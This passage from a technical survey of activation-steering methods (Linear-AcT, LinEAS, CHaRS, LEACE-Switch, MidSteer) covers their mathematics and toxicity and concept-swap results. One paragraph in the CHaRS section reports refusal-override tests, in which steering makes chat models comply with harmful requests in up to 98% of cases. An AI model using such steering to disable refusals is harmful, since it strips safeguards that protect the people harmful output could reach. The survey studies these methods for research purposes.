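Rodríguez and colleagues observe that most activations have single-peaked distributions, and they leave distributions with several peaks out of scope. However, activations can form clusters even when every coordinate has a single peak. If the centres of two clusters differ by half a standard deviation in each of 400 independent coordinates, each coordinate has one peak, but the centres are ten standard deviations apart.

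### Are earlier methods all mean transport?

Rodríguez and colleagues also use their framework to argue that most existing steering methods amount to mean transport. Contrastive activation addition has a slope of 1 and a shift of $m_b - m_a$, so it is exactly mean transport. Turner and colleagues' method also has a slope of 1, but takes its shift from a single pair of prompts. ITI-C, a version of inference-time intervention, shifts attention heads along the direction of a trained classifier. AURA, which dampens neurons that respond to toxic text, has a slope below 1 and no shift.

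All these methods fit the template $\omega a + \beta$, but only some match means. A classifier's direction can differ greatly from the difference in means, as in the running example, and a pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate of that difference. It would be safer to say that most earlier methods are translations.

The paper also argues that its strength $\lambda$ is easier to interpret than the multipliers of earlier methods, because $\lambda = 1$ means full transport. But the usual multiplier for the difference in means already has this meaning. With a slope of 1, the blend $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(a + m_b - m_a)$ simplifies to $a + \lambda(m_b - m_a)$, which is the usual formula. The two formulas differ only when the slope is not 1.

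### What the slope adds in practice

To test toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts and counted the continuations that a RoBERTa classifier flagged. *Mean-AcT* is their version without the slope. For each method, the table shows the best layer type and strength among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by no more than one point.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
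|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ITI-C | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | ITI-C | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

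The slope makes no visible difference to toxicity but helps slightly with truthfulness. On the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, Gemma's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with Mean-AcT and to 26.0% with Linear-AcT. Llama's rose from 25.5% to 32.9% with Mean-AcT and to 33.2% with Linear-AcT.

The clearest benefit of Linear-AcT is that its strength is easier to choose. In a test that made Gemma write about seven everyday concepts, such as clouds or football, Linear-AcT worked best near $\lambda = 1$, as the theory predicts. At that strength, a language model classified 87% of the sentences as containing the concept. Mean-AcT needed a strength of about 2.5. On the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, Linear-AcT at full strength raised the share of pictures in a requested style from about 12% to 95%, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original prompt.

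### LinEAS: training all layers together

Sequential fitting accounts for earlier maps but not later ones, so a map that fits its own layer may cause problems in later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which instead trains the maps of all layers at once. Each map again has one slope and one shift per coordinate.

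At every layer, the training loss compares the edited source activations with the unedited target activations. It sorts both sets of values in each coordinate, pairs them by rank, and adds up the squared differences. This is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport of how far apart the two samples are. Gradient descent lowers the sum over all layers, so a map at layer 3 can change to reduce a mismatch at layer 10, which no closed formula for a single layer can do.

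An optional penalty pulls each slope towards 1 and each shift towards 0, so that many coordinates, or whole layers, are not edited. With this penalty, Rodríguez and colleagues report lower toxicity than Linear-AcT and ITI-C while editing 100 to 1,000 times fewer neurons.

In the toxicity tests, which used no such penalty, 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences were enough for training. LinEAS reduced toxicity 5.5-fold on Gemma-2-2B. On that model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched or beat a model fine-tuned with rewards from the same classifier that scored the test. On DeepSeek-7B, LinEAS and Linear-AcT did about equally well.

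*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) independently compares Linear-AcT and LinEAS, with 2,000 comments per class. On prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a dataset designed to provoke toxic replies, a classifier flagged 23.2% of replies from an unedited Llama-3.2-3B as toxic, 16.6% with Linear-AcT and 12.0% with LinEAS. MMLU accuracy fell from 56.2% to 51.7% with Linear-AcT and to 55.4% with LinEAS. The two methods were much closer on Gemma-2-2B, where 4.8% of replies were flagged with Linear-AcT and 3.6% with LinEAS, and the MMLU scores were nearly the same. So the joint training in LinEAS can help considerably, but it doesn't on every model.

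LinEAS no longer guarantees that the means match exactly, because training only reduces the mismatch, or that the edit is the smallest possible, because the basic loss does not penalise large changes to activations. Training also applies the maps only to source texts, never to texts that should stay unchanged. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* added a learned, input-dependent strength to LinEAS and trained it on the same loss. The strength went to almost 1 for every input, because nothing in the loss favoured leaving an input unchanged. The paper fixed this by adding a second loss term that penalises changes to activations that should stay the same.

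### CHaRS: a separate shift for each cluster

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS; Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) handles clusters by modeling each class as a mixture of normal distributions. The optimal map between two such mixtures generally has no closed form, so CHaRS matches whole clusters and moves the points accordingly.

The method first divides each class into $K$ clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of $K$ centres and adjusts the centres until they settle. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the source and target centres. A *transport plan* $P$ states how much of source cluster $i$ goes to target cluster $j$. Its rows must add up to the shares of the source clusters and its columns to those of the target clusters. CHaRS chooses the plan that minimises

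$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|a_i - b_j\|^2 + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The first term favours short moves. The second, an entropy term, spreads each source cluster over several targets and makes the problem quick to solve. A small $\varepsilon$ gives a plan that pairs nearby clusters, while a large $\varepsilon$ spreads every source cluster over nearly all the targets.

For an input $x$, the edit then blends the shifts $b_j - a_i$, giving more weight to source clusters near $x$:

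$$x \mapsto x + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(x, a_i)\,(b_j - a_i)}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(x, a_i)}, \qquad k(x, a_i) = e^{-\|x - a_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With one cluster per class, the map simply adds $\alpha\delta$. With several clusters per class, it is no longer affine, so we cannot merge it into the preceding layer.

In the two-cluster example, a sharp plan pairs $(0, 1)$ with $(6, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ with $(2, -1)$, since this pairing has an average squared distance of 20 and the alternative has 24. The shifts are $(6, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. How much an input benefits depends on both the plan and the width of the kernel $k$. The table follows the centre of the upper source cluster, which should end at $(6, 1)$:

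| Edit | Where $(0, 1)$ lands |
|---|---|
| Adding $\delta$ | $(4, 1)$ |
| MiMiC | $(5.67, 0.94)$ |
| CHaRS, sharp plan, narrow kernel ($\sigma^2 = 0.5$) | $(5.93, 1)$ |
| CHaRS, sharp plan, wide kernel ($\sigma^2 = 20$) | $(4.10, 1)$ |
| CHaRS, blurred plan ($\varepsilon = 22$), narrow kernel | $(4.17, 0.12)$ |

The point moves to its target without smearing the cluster only when the plan is sharp and the kernel is narrow. A wide kernel weights both shifts almost equally, so the point again moves by roughly the difference in means. A blurred plan is worse because it sends both clusters towards the overall target mean, where there are no target points.

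The final formula in CHaRS uses little of the theory of transport between mixtures. Estimates of a full covariance for every cluster would be too noisy, so CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have the same covariance and only shifts them. Letting each cluster have its own variance per coordinate brought no improvement. The edit doesn't guarantee that the classes have equal covariances afterwards, and even their means generally agree only approximately. A successful k-means run also doesn't show that a concept has clusters, since k-means will divide any set of points into as many parts as we ask for.

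### The reported gains of CHaRS

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT for reducing toxicity, fitting the layers in sequence for both:

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5 |
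| Llama-3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4 |

Toxicity is lower in every case. Perplexity is slightly higher and MMLU slightly lower than with Linear-AcT on all three models, although the paper says there is no loss of general ability. Part of the drop in toxicity could come from a stronger edit, which usually lowers both toxicity and fluency.

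A second set of tests measured how often steering overrides a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. On all seven models tested, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, CHaRS succeeded more often than adding the difference in means. The largest gaps were on Gemma-2-9B (98.1% against 91.3%) and Qwen2.5-32B (89.4% against 82.7%). The test set had only 104 requests, so each of these gaps amounts to seven requests. Both edits also lowered Gemma-2-9B's average score on a set of short benchmarks from 71 to 51 or 52.

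The number of clusters had no predictable effect, and for at least some models the reported result is the best from a range of cluster counts. The transport plan's lead over nearest-neighbour pairing depends on this choice. On Qwen2.5-7B with five clusters, the plan reached 95.2%, compared with 76.9% for pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour and 42.3% for spreading every cluster uniformly. When each method used its best number of clusters, nearest-neighbour pairing reached 94.2%, one request fewer than the transport plan.

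Forty-four participants compared images that FLUX.1 had generated with CHaRS and with Linear-AcT. For cyberpunk images, they preferred CHaRS for style in 54% of the comparisons and for faithfulness to the caption in 60%. For sketches, they preferred it in 79% and 63%, respectively.

### How much of CHaRS is the difference in means?

The toxicity tests never compared CHaRS with its own one-cluster version. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, makes that comparison and proves an identity that explains the outcome. Let $p_i$ be the share of source cluster $i$, and $D_i$ the average of its shifts, weighted by where the plan sends it. For every plan,

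$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \delta.$$

This holds because each source cluster sends out exactly its share of the mass and each target cluster receives exactly its share. The weighted average of the shifts is therefore the shift from the overall source mean to the overall target mean. In the two-cluster example, $(6, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ average to $(4, 0)$, and the shifts of the blurred plan also average to $(4, 0)$.

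If an input gives weight $w_i(x)$ to cluster $i$, its total push is

$$d(x) = \delta + \sum_i \big(w_i(x) - p_i\big) D_i.$$

CHaRS can thus differ from the difference in means only where the weights differ from the cluster shares, and they hardly differ with the default settings in the released code. The code fits four clusters to averages of whole texts but applies the map to single tokens. The cluster centres lie close together and far from any token, so every token is about equally far from all four. As a result, the average push differs from $\delta$ by at most 2.7% of its length.

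Makarov ran the released code on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with 3,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. CHaRS was statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight tests, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. He did not find the published advantage over Linear-AcT either, though he used different decoding and did not test Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where the published gains are largest. He also did not repeat the refusal experiments.

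Other settings do behave differently from the difference in means. Makarov fitted 32 clusters to individual tokens, with a sharp plan and a narrow kernel, and steered a single layer. At three times the normal strength, this *selective map* left 39% less toxicity than the difference in means on Gemma and 61% less on Granite. The selective map had higher perplexity at equal strength, by 17% on Granite. But when he raised the strength of the difference in means until it removed as much toxicity, the selective map had lower perplexity, by 7% on Gemma and 12.5% on Granite.

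The selective map's gain over the difference in means may come largely from a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently. In Makarov's control experiment, a map built from the same clusters that pushes every token almost identically also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference in means on both models. On Gemma, the selective map's toxicity was not significantly lower than the control's. The gain on Gemma is also less certain because it shrinks to 9% and 21% under two other toxicity classifiers, and the 21% reduction is not statistically significant.

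A blurred plan did as much harm as the two-cluster example suggests. With $\varepsilon$ set to the median squared distance between centres, the default in the code, the selective map reduced text to repeated fragments at strength 3. CHaRS avoids this failure at its default settings because its kernel is so wide that the plan has little effect.

### Do the maps survive quantization?

Operators often *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes every representation, including those used to fit a steering map. Makarov tested INT8, which uses eight bits per weight, and NF4, which uses four.

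At strength 3, the selective map still removed 88% to 92% of the quantized model's toxicity. It left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the difference in means did on Gemma, and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Maps fitted at full precision also worked on the NF4 models. They did not leave significantly more toxicity than refitted maps, and the confidence intervals rule out an increase larger than 14% of the toxicity left by the difference in means.

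The identity helps explain this stability. When the weights account for cluster shares, the average push stays near $\delta$. At the default kernel width, NF4 moved both the average push and $\delta$ by 11% to 13% of their length. When Makarov left the shares out, restarting k-means with another random seed alone moved the average push by 12% to 29%.

These results come from two small models and one behaviour. He also chose the settings partly using the same prompts he evaluated them on, although the advantage held at other layers and with other seeds.

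### Weighting the examples

Flaws in the data affect even a good map. A sentence labelled "toxic" may be only weakly toxic and bring in an unrelated topic, yet every method described so far gives it as much weight as the clearest example. Dixon and colleagues give more weight to the examples that contribute most to the model's representation of the concept.

They start with prompts that have two possible completions, one with the concept and one without, such as "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". The difference in log-probability per token between the two measures the model's tendency towards the concept. An *influence function* then estimates how this measure would change if a given example had more weight in training. It multiplies the gradient of the measure by the inverse of a matrix describing the curvature of the loss, and by the gradient of the loss on the example. The curvature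 term gives higher scores to examples that strengthen the concept without disturbing the model's other predictions.

Each layer gets its own scores, which a softmax turns into positive weights that sum to 1. A temperature controls how unequal the weights are. The transport step then pairs probability mass by rank instead of pairing single points. In the earlier example with target values 1, 5 and 6, giving the value 1 twice the weight of each of the others lowers the target mean from 4 to 3.25 and the fitted slope from 2.5 to about 2.4. To suppress a concept, the method weights the source examples instead of the target examples.

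The researchers applied the weights to both Linear-AcT and LinEAS. The table gives the share of replies to TET prompts that a language model judged toxic:

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | WikiText perplexity | MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic | WikiText perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 32.3 | 55.0 | 22.4% | 24.2 | 56.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 9.8% | 32.4 | 52.4 | 19.3% | 26.1 | 51.7 |
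| Linear-AcT, weighted | 5.9% | 51.6 | 43.8 | 19.5% | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 8.3% | 32.4 | 52.0 | 11.5% | 25.5 | 55.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 7.3% | 34.6 | 52.0 | 9.7% | 25.1 | 55.4 |

Weighted LinEAS is the better of the two. It lowers toxicity a little further with almost no damage to the models. The improvement is larger on the paper's main toxicity measure, which falls from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama. Weighted Linear-AcT damages the models, and on Llama it leaves MMLU accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing.

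Weighting does more damage when the aim is to make a model mention an object. On Gemma, it raised the concept score of Linear-AcT only from 0.71 to 0.72, but increased WikiText perplexity from 91 to 1,010. On Llama, it lowered the concept score from 0.25 to 0.03. Weighting LinEAS raised the Llama score from 0.29 to 0.42 but reduced MMLU from 49.7% to 41.0%. For truthfulness, weighted Linear-AcT put more probability on true answers than the unweighted version on both models, but with 1,024 training pairs it did not choose the correct answer more often.

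With weights, Linear-AcT matches a weighted mean instead of the class mean, so a linear probe trained on the original labels may again find a difference. If a few examples have most of the weight, the slopes depend mostly on those examples.

It remains unclear whether the compute-intensive curvature calculation is needed. Dixon and colleagues show that it ranks examples differently from a score that takes little compute, the projection onto a difference in mean activations. The rank correlation between the two is 0.32 across examples. A different ranking isn't necessarily better, and they leave a systematic comparison with other ways of weighting the examples to future work.

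## Swapping one concept for another

A swap exchanges two class means, whereas erasure and one-way steering make them coincide. For example, representations of horses take on the statistics of motorcycle representations, and in the simplest version the reverse also happens. Researchers have used swaps to test how a network uses a piece of information and to replace one subject with another in generated text and images.

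### Flipping a grammatical feature

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses a swap to test whether BERT, a model that predicts masked words, chooses verb forms the way English requires. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it should prefer "are", which agrees with "officers".

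Their method, *AlterRep*, builds on INLP, the erasure method that trains a series of probes. They trained probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight perpendicular unit directions $w_1, \dots, w_8$. INLP would delete the components of a representation $h$ along these directions. AlterRep keeps the components but chooses their signs:

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

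Here $h_N$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to all eight directions. Every probe classifies $h^+$ as inside a relative clause and $h^-$ as outside one, wherever the word was originally. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit flips the sign of any of the eight components that has the wrong sign and leaves the others unchanged. The main experiments used $\alpha = 4$, which also makes all eight components four times as large. The edit is not affine because it uses absolute values.

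The researchers edited the representation of the masked verb in one layer at a time and measured the *probability of error*, which is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the probability of error was 8% before any edit. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but BERT had already chosen the right form in 95% of the sentences. In sentences where it had chosen the wrong form, the same edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and corrected up to 30% of the choices.

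Several controls support the conclusion that BERT uses this feature to choose the verb. Flipping random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. The edits also had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or where both nouns had the same number. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly. However, step sizes of 6 and 8 began to affect the control sentences as well.

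A probe could detect relative clauses with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings, but the predicted effects appeared only in the middle layers. A probe's success at a layer therefore did not show that the model used the information there. The researchers also warn against concluding that a feature is unused when an edit has no effect. Later layers are nonlinear, so a linear edit may fail to change the output even where the feature matters.

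AlterRep controls what the probes predict, but not where it moves the class means. In the running example, the best probe points along $(1, -1)$, and reflecting a point along that direction swaps its two coordinates. The class 1 mean moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The probe now gives it the average score of class 0, but the class 0 mean is at $(-1, 0)$. To swap the means, we have to put a condition on them and not only on the probe.

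### Doubling the LEACE correction

Gaintseva and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, define a swap by the covariance between representation and label. LEACE makes it zero. Their *LEACE-Switch* keeps its size and reverses its sign:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|AX + b - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z).$$

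For a binary label, the constraint is $A\delta = -\delta$. They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but the derivation of LEACE also works with one change. The best $b$ again keeps the overall mean $\mu$ in place. Let $M = (A - I)\Sigma^{1/2}$, so that the sum of its squared entries is the mean squared change, and let $v = W\delta$ be the whitened difference in means. The constraint is now $Mv = -2\delta$ instead of the $Mv = -\delta$ used for LEACE.

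Each row of $M$ must therefore have a prescribed dot product with $v$. The shortest row that achieves this is parallel to $v$, and if we double the dot product, we double the row. The smallest swap is thus LEACE with twice the correction:

$$x \mapsto x - 2\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

In the running example, with the coordinates now called $x$ and $y$, LEACE maps $(x, y)$ to $(y, y)$ and LEACE-Switch maps it to $(2y - x,\, y)$. For example, LEACE moves $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, and LEACE-Switch moves it twice as far in the same direction, to $(-1, 1)$. The mean squared change under LEACE-Switch is always four times that under LEACE, and in this example it is 8. If we knew the labels, we could exchange the means by moving each class by the full $\delta$ towards the other, with a mean squared change of only 4.

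In whitened coordinates, LEACE-Switch is an ordinary reflection, so it preserves the overall mean and covariance, and applying it twice restores every point. If the two classes have the same covariance, each keeps it. If they are also normally distributed and equally common, they exchange their entire distributions. When the covariances differ, the classes do not generally exchange shapes. In one dimension, the map is $x \mapsto 2\mu - x$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean, so a narrow class that takes the place of a wide one stays narrow.

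Steering practitioners already used a simpler reflection, $h \mapsto h - 2(h \cdot s)s$, where $s$ is the unit vector along the difference in means. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE-Switch reduces to this reflection when the data have mean zero and identity covariance. On other data, the simpler reflection can distort the classes. In the running example, it sends $(x, y)$ to $(-x, y)$, which exchanges the means but also reverses the correlation within each class, so points farther to the right in a class now tend to be lower. Its mean squared change is 12, compared with 8 for LEACE-Switch.

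### When the means do not trade places

Reversing the covariance reverses $\delta$, but it exchanges the class means exactly only if the classes are equally common. With $p = P(Z = 1)$, the class means start at $\mu - p\delta$ and $\mu + (1-p)\delta$. Reflecting each of them through $\mu$ gives

$$\mu_0 \mapsto \mu + p\,\delta, \qquad \mu_1 \mapsto \mu - (1-p)\,\delta.$$

The class 1 mean therefore reaches the old class 0 mean, $\mu - p\delta$, only when $p = 1/2$. If class 1 makes up a tenth of the running example, $\mu$ is $(-0.8, 0)$. The class 1 mean then moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(-2.6, 0)$, well past the old class 0 mean at $(-1, 0)$, while the class 0 mean moves only from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-0.6, 0)$. The edit reverses the difference in means and preserves its length, but it moves neither class mean to where the other one was.

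We can correct this by reflecting around the midpoint between the class means instead of the overall mean. This changes the constant but not the matrix $A$, and of all affine maps that exchange the means exactly, the result has the smallest mean squared change. It shifts the overall mean by $(1 - 2p)\delta$, which adds $(1-2p)^2\|\delta\|^2$ to the mean squared change. When class 1 makes up a tenth of the data, the mean squared change rises from 5.44 to 8.

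The same calculation explains why LEACE-Switch needs a dataset made up of the two concepts. Suppose $Z$ marks horses in a large, general collection of texts. Class 0 is then all texts without horses, rather than just texts about motorcycles, and because $p$ is small, $\mu$ lies close to the class 0 mean. The swap sends the horse mean to the opposite side of $\mu$, at nearly the same distance, where there may be no texts. Gaintseva and colleagues state the requirement as $P(Z=1) + P(Z=0) = 1$, but any binary label satisfies this. Class 0 must also consist of the concept that will replace class 1.

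LEACE-Switch also applies to labels with more than two values, but it reflects each class mean through the overall mean, which need not move it to the mean of another class. For example, if three equally common classes have their means at the corners of a triangle, the edited means form the same triangle rotated by 180 degrees, and none of them matches the original mean of another class.

### A reflection works in both directions

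LEACE-Switch applies the same map to every input, whether or not the input needs changing, so a reflection that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. This may be useful for exchanging two concepts throughout a dataset. But if the aim is to suppress the source concept, the edit introduces it whenever a user asks for the target.

Shrinking the reflection still changes the target. At half the correction, the reflection becomes LEACE, which moves both means to a common point. We need a constraint that treats the target concept differently from the source.

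### MidSteer: giving the source the target's covariance

Gaintseva and colleagues' more general method, *MidSteer* (short for Minimal Disturbance Concept Steering), uses two labels. $Z_1$ marks inputs that show the source concept and $Z_2$ marks those that show the target. The other inputs may show neither. The constraint is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X,\, Z_2).$$

After the edit, the representation should vary with the source label as it used to vary with the target label. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two original covariances. The constraint becomes $Ac_1 = c_2$, or $M(Wc_1) = c_2 - c_1$ in terms of the matrix $M$ above. The same argument about the shortest rows gives the solution:

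$$f(x) = x + \frac{c_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}c_1}\,(c_2 - c_1).$$

The fraction measures how strongly $x$ shows the source concept, just as in LEACE. The map then takes away that much of $c_1$ and puts the same amount of $c_2$ in its place. Special cases follow by choosing $c_2$:

- If $c_2 = 0$, the map only removes $c_1$, and MidSteer is LEACE. This happens, for example, when $Z_2$ is constant because no input shows the target concept.
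- If the labels are complementary, $Z_2 = 1 - Z_1$, then $c_2 = -c_1$ and MidSteer is LEACE-Switch.
- If $c_2 = c_1$, the constraint already holds and the map leaves everything unchanged.

The formula also extends to several source–target pairs at once. The covariance matrices then have one column per pair, and the constraint requires $A$ to map each source column to the matching target column. This is always possible if the source columns are linearly independent. If two pairs had the same source column but different target columns, no matrix could satisfy the constraint. All the experiments use a single pair.

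### Frequencies and where the source lands

A covariance with a binary label reflects how common the concept is as well as how far its mean lies from the average. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the vectors from the overall mean to the source and target means, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the shares of inputs that show each concept. Then $c_1 = p_1d_1$ and $c_2 = p_2d_2$, and the map becomes

$$f(x) = x + t(x)\left(\frac{p_2}{p_1}\,d_2 - d_1\right), \qquad t(x) = \frac{d_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}d_1}.$$

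The score $t$ averages 0 over the whole dataset and 1 over the source inputs, so the source mean lands at $\mu + (p_2/p_1)\,d_2$. If the concepts are equally common, this is the target mean. If horses make up 10% of the data and motorcycles 5%, the horse mean lands halfway between the overall mean and the motorcycle mean. If motorcycles make up 20%, it lands in the same direction but twice as far from the overall mean as the motorcycle mean is. The meaning of the concepts doesn't justify this rescaling, and using equally large samples of the two concepts avoids it.

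### When target inputs stay where they are

MidSteer leaves the target mean unchanged if the average score $t$ of target inputs is zero, which requires

$$d_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}d_2 = 0.$$

In whitened coordinates, the directions from the overall mean to the source and to the target must be perpendicular. If a dataset contains only source and target inputs, the two directions are exactly opposite, and MidSteer is a reflection again. The directions can be perpendicular in a broad dataset where most inputs show neither concept.

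Suppose such a dataset has mean zero and identity covariance. Horses and motorcycles each make up a tenth of it, with means at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The condition holds, and MidSteer sends $(x, y)$ to $(0,\, x + y)$. Reflecting along the difference between the two means swaps the coordinates instead. The table also includes a cow at $(1, 0)$, which is half as horse-like as the average horse. The last column shows the result of multiplying the MidSteer correction by three.

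| Input | Original | Reflection | MidSteer | MidSteer, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average horse | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(-4, 6)$ |
| Average motorcycle | $(0, 2)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ |
| Cow | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(-2, 3)$ |

MidSteer moves the horses and keeps the motorcycle mean in place, though individual motorcycles can still move. For example, one at $(0.5, 2)$ moves to $(0, 2.5)$. The cow moves as far under MidSteer as under the reflection, so the new constraint protects the target but not other concepts that resemble the source.

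In this ideal case, MidSteer gives horses and motorcycles the same mean instead of swapping them, so the edited representation linearly guards the distinction between them. Any affine map that applies to all inputs, moves the source mean onto the target mean and leaves the target mean alone must do the same, because it sends the difference between the two means to zero. One-way replacement without labels therefore erases the distinction by merging the two means at the target. This addresses Singh and colleagues' objection to detoxification by erasure, that the classes may merge in the wrong place. Unlike LEACE-Switch, which is its own inverse, the map can't be undone.

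### From horses to motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues compared three edits: the simple reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer. In image generators, they edited the output of every cross-attention layer, where the prompt influences the image. They estimated the concept covariances from 1,000 prompts and the overall covariance from 50,000 broad prompts. The concept covariances take about a minute to compute on one H100 chip, and the overall covariance can be reused for every concept.

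For each concept, they generated ten images from each of 80 templates, such as "a sketch of a …". The *CLIP score* measures how well an image matches a word, here on a scale where a clear match gets about 70. They also used *FID*, which compares the edited images with those of the unedited model. FID fits a normal distribution to image features from each set and computes the squared transport cost between the two, the same quantity that MiMiC attains between normal classes. Higher values mean a larger change. The results for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with each method at the strength its formula prescribes, were:

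| Edit | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 | – |
| Simple reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 | 212.4 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 | 12.7 |

MidSteer and the two reflections turn horses into motorcycles equally well. On motorcycle prompts, the reflections produce horses and lower the motorcycle score to about 53, while MidSteer leaves it at 70.7. The reflections' failure was predictable from their constraint. MidSteer's success was less certain, because it preserves the target concept only if the whitened directions are nearly perpendicular. The low FID suggests that they are for this pair. Results were similar on a second image generator, SANA, where the motorcycle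 score was 70.5 before MidSteer and 70.4 after.

Whitening reduced the side effects on other subjects. The FID for cow prompts was 42.7 with the simple reflection, 25.2 with LEACE-Switch and 23.9 with MidSteer. This fits the theory, since the simple reflection is the smallest edit only for standardised data, while the other two account for the actual covariance.

### The prescribed strength fails on text

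Each edit multiplies its correction by a strength $\beta$. For MidSteer, $\beta = 1$ satisfies the constraint. For the other two edits, $\beta = 1$ erases the concept and $\beta = 2$ swaps it for the other. In the language model experiments, Gaintseva and colleagues edited the output of every self-attention layer. They then used language models to score how strongly each answer was about a concept, from 0 to 10. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores for Llama-2-7B-chat.

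| Edit | $\beta$ | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle | Cow prompts: cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Simple reflection | 2 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer | 2 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
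| MidSteer | 5 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

At the strength where the theorem holds, MidSteer does almost nothing, and the model keeps writing about horses. It works well at $\beta = 2$ and almost perfectly at $\beta = 3$. Erasure also needs a higher strength. In the same model, LEACE at $\beta = 1$ lowered the horse score only from 8.6 to 8.5, as rated by a Llama 3.1 judge. At $\beta = 3$ the horse score fell to 0.2, but the cow score on cow prompts also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3. The same strength did much less damage in Qwen2.5-7B, where the horse score was 0.6 and the cow score was still 8.3.

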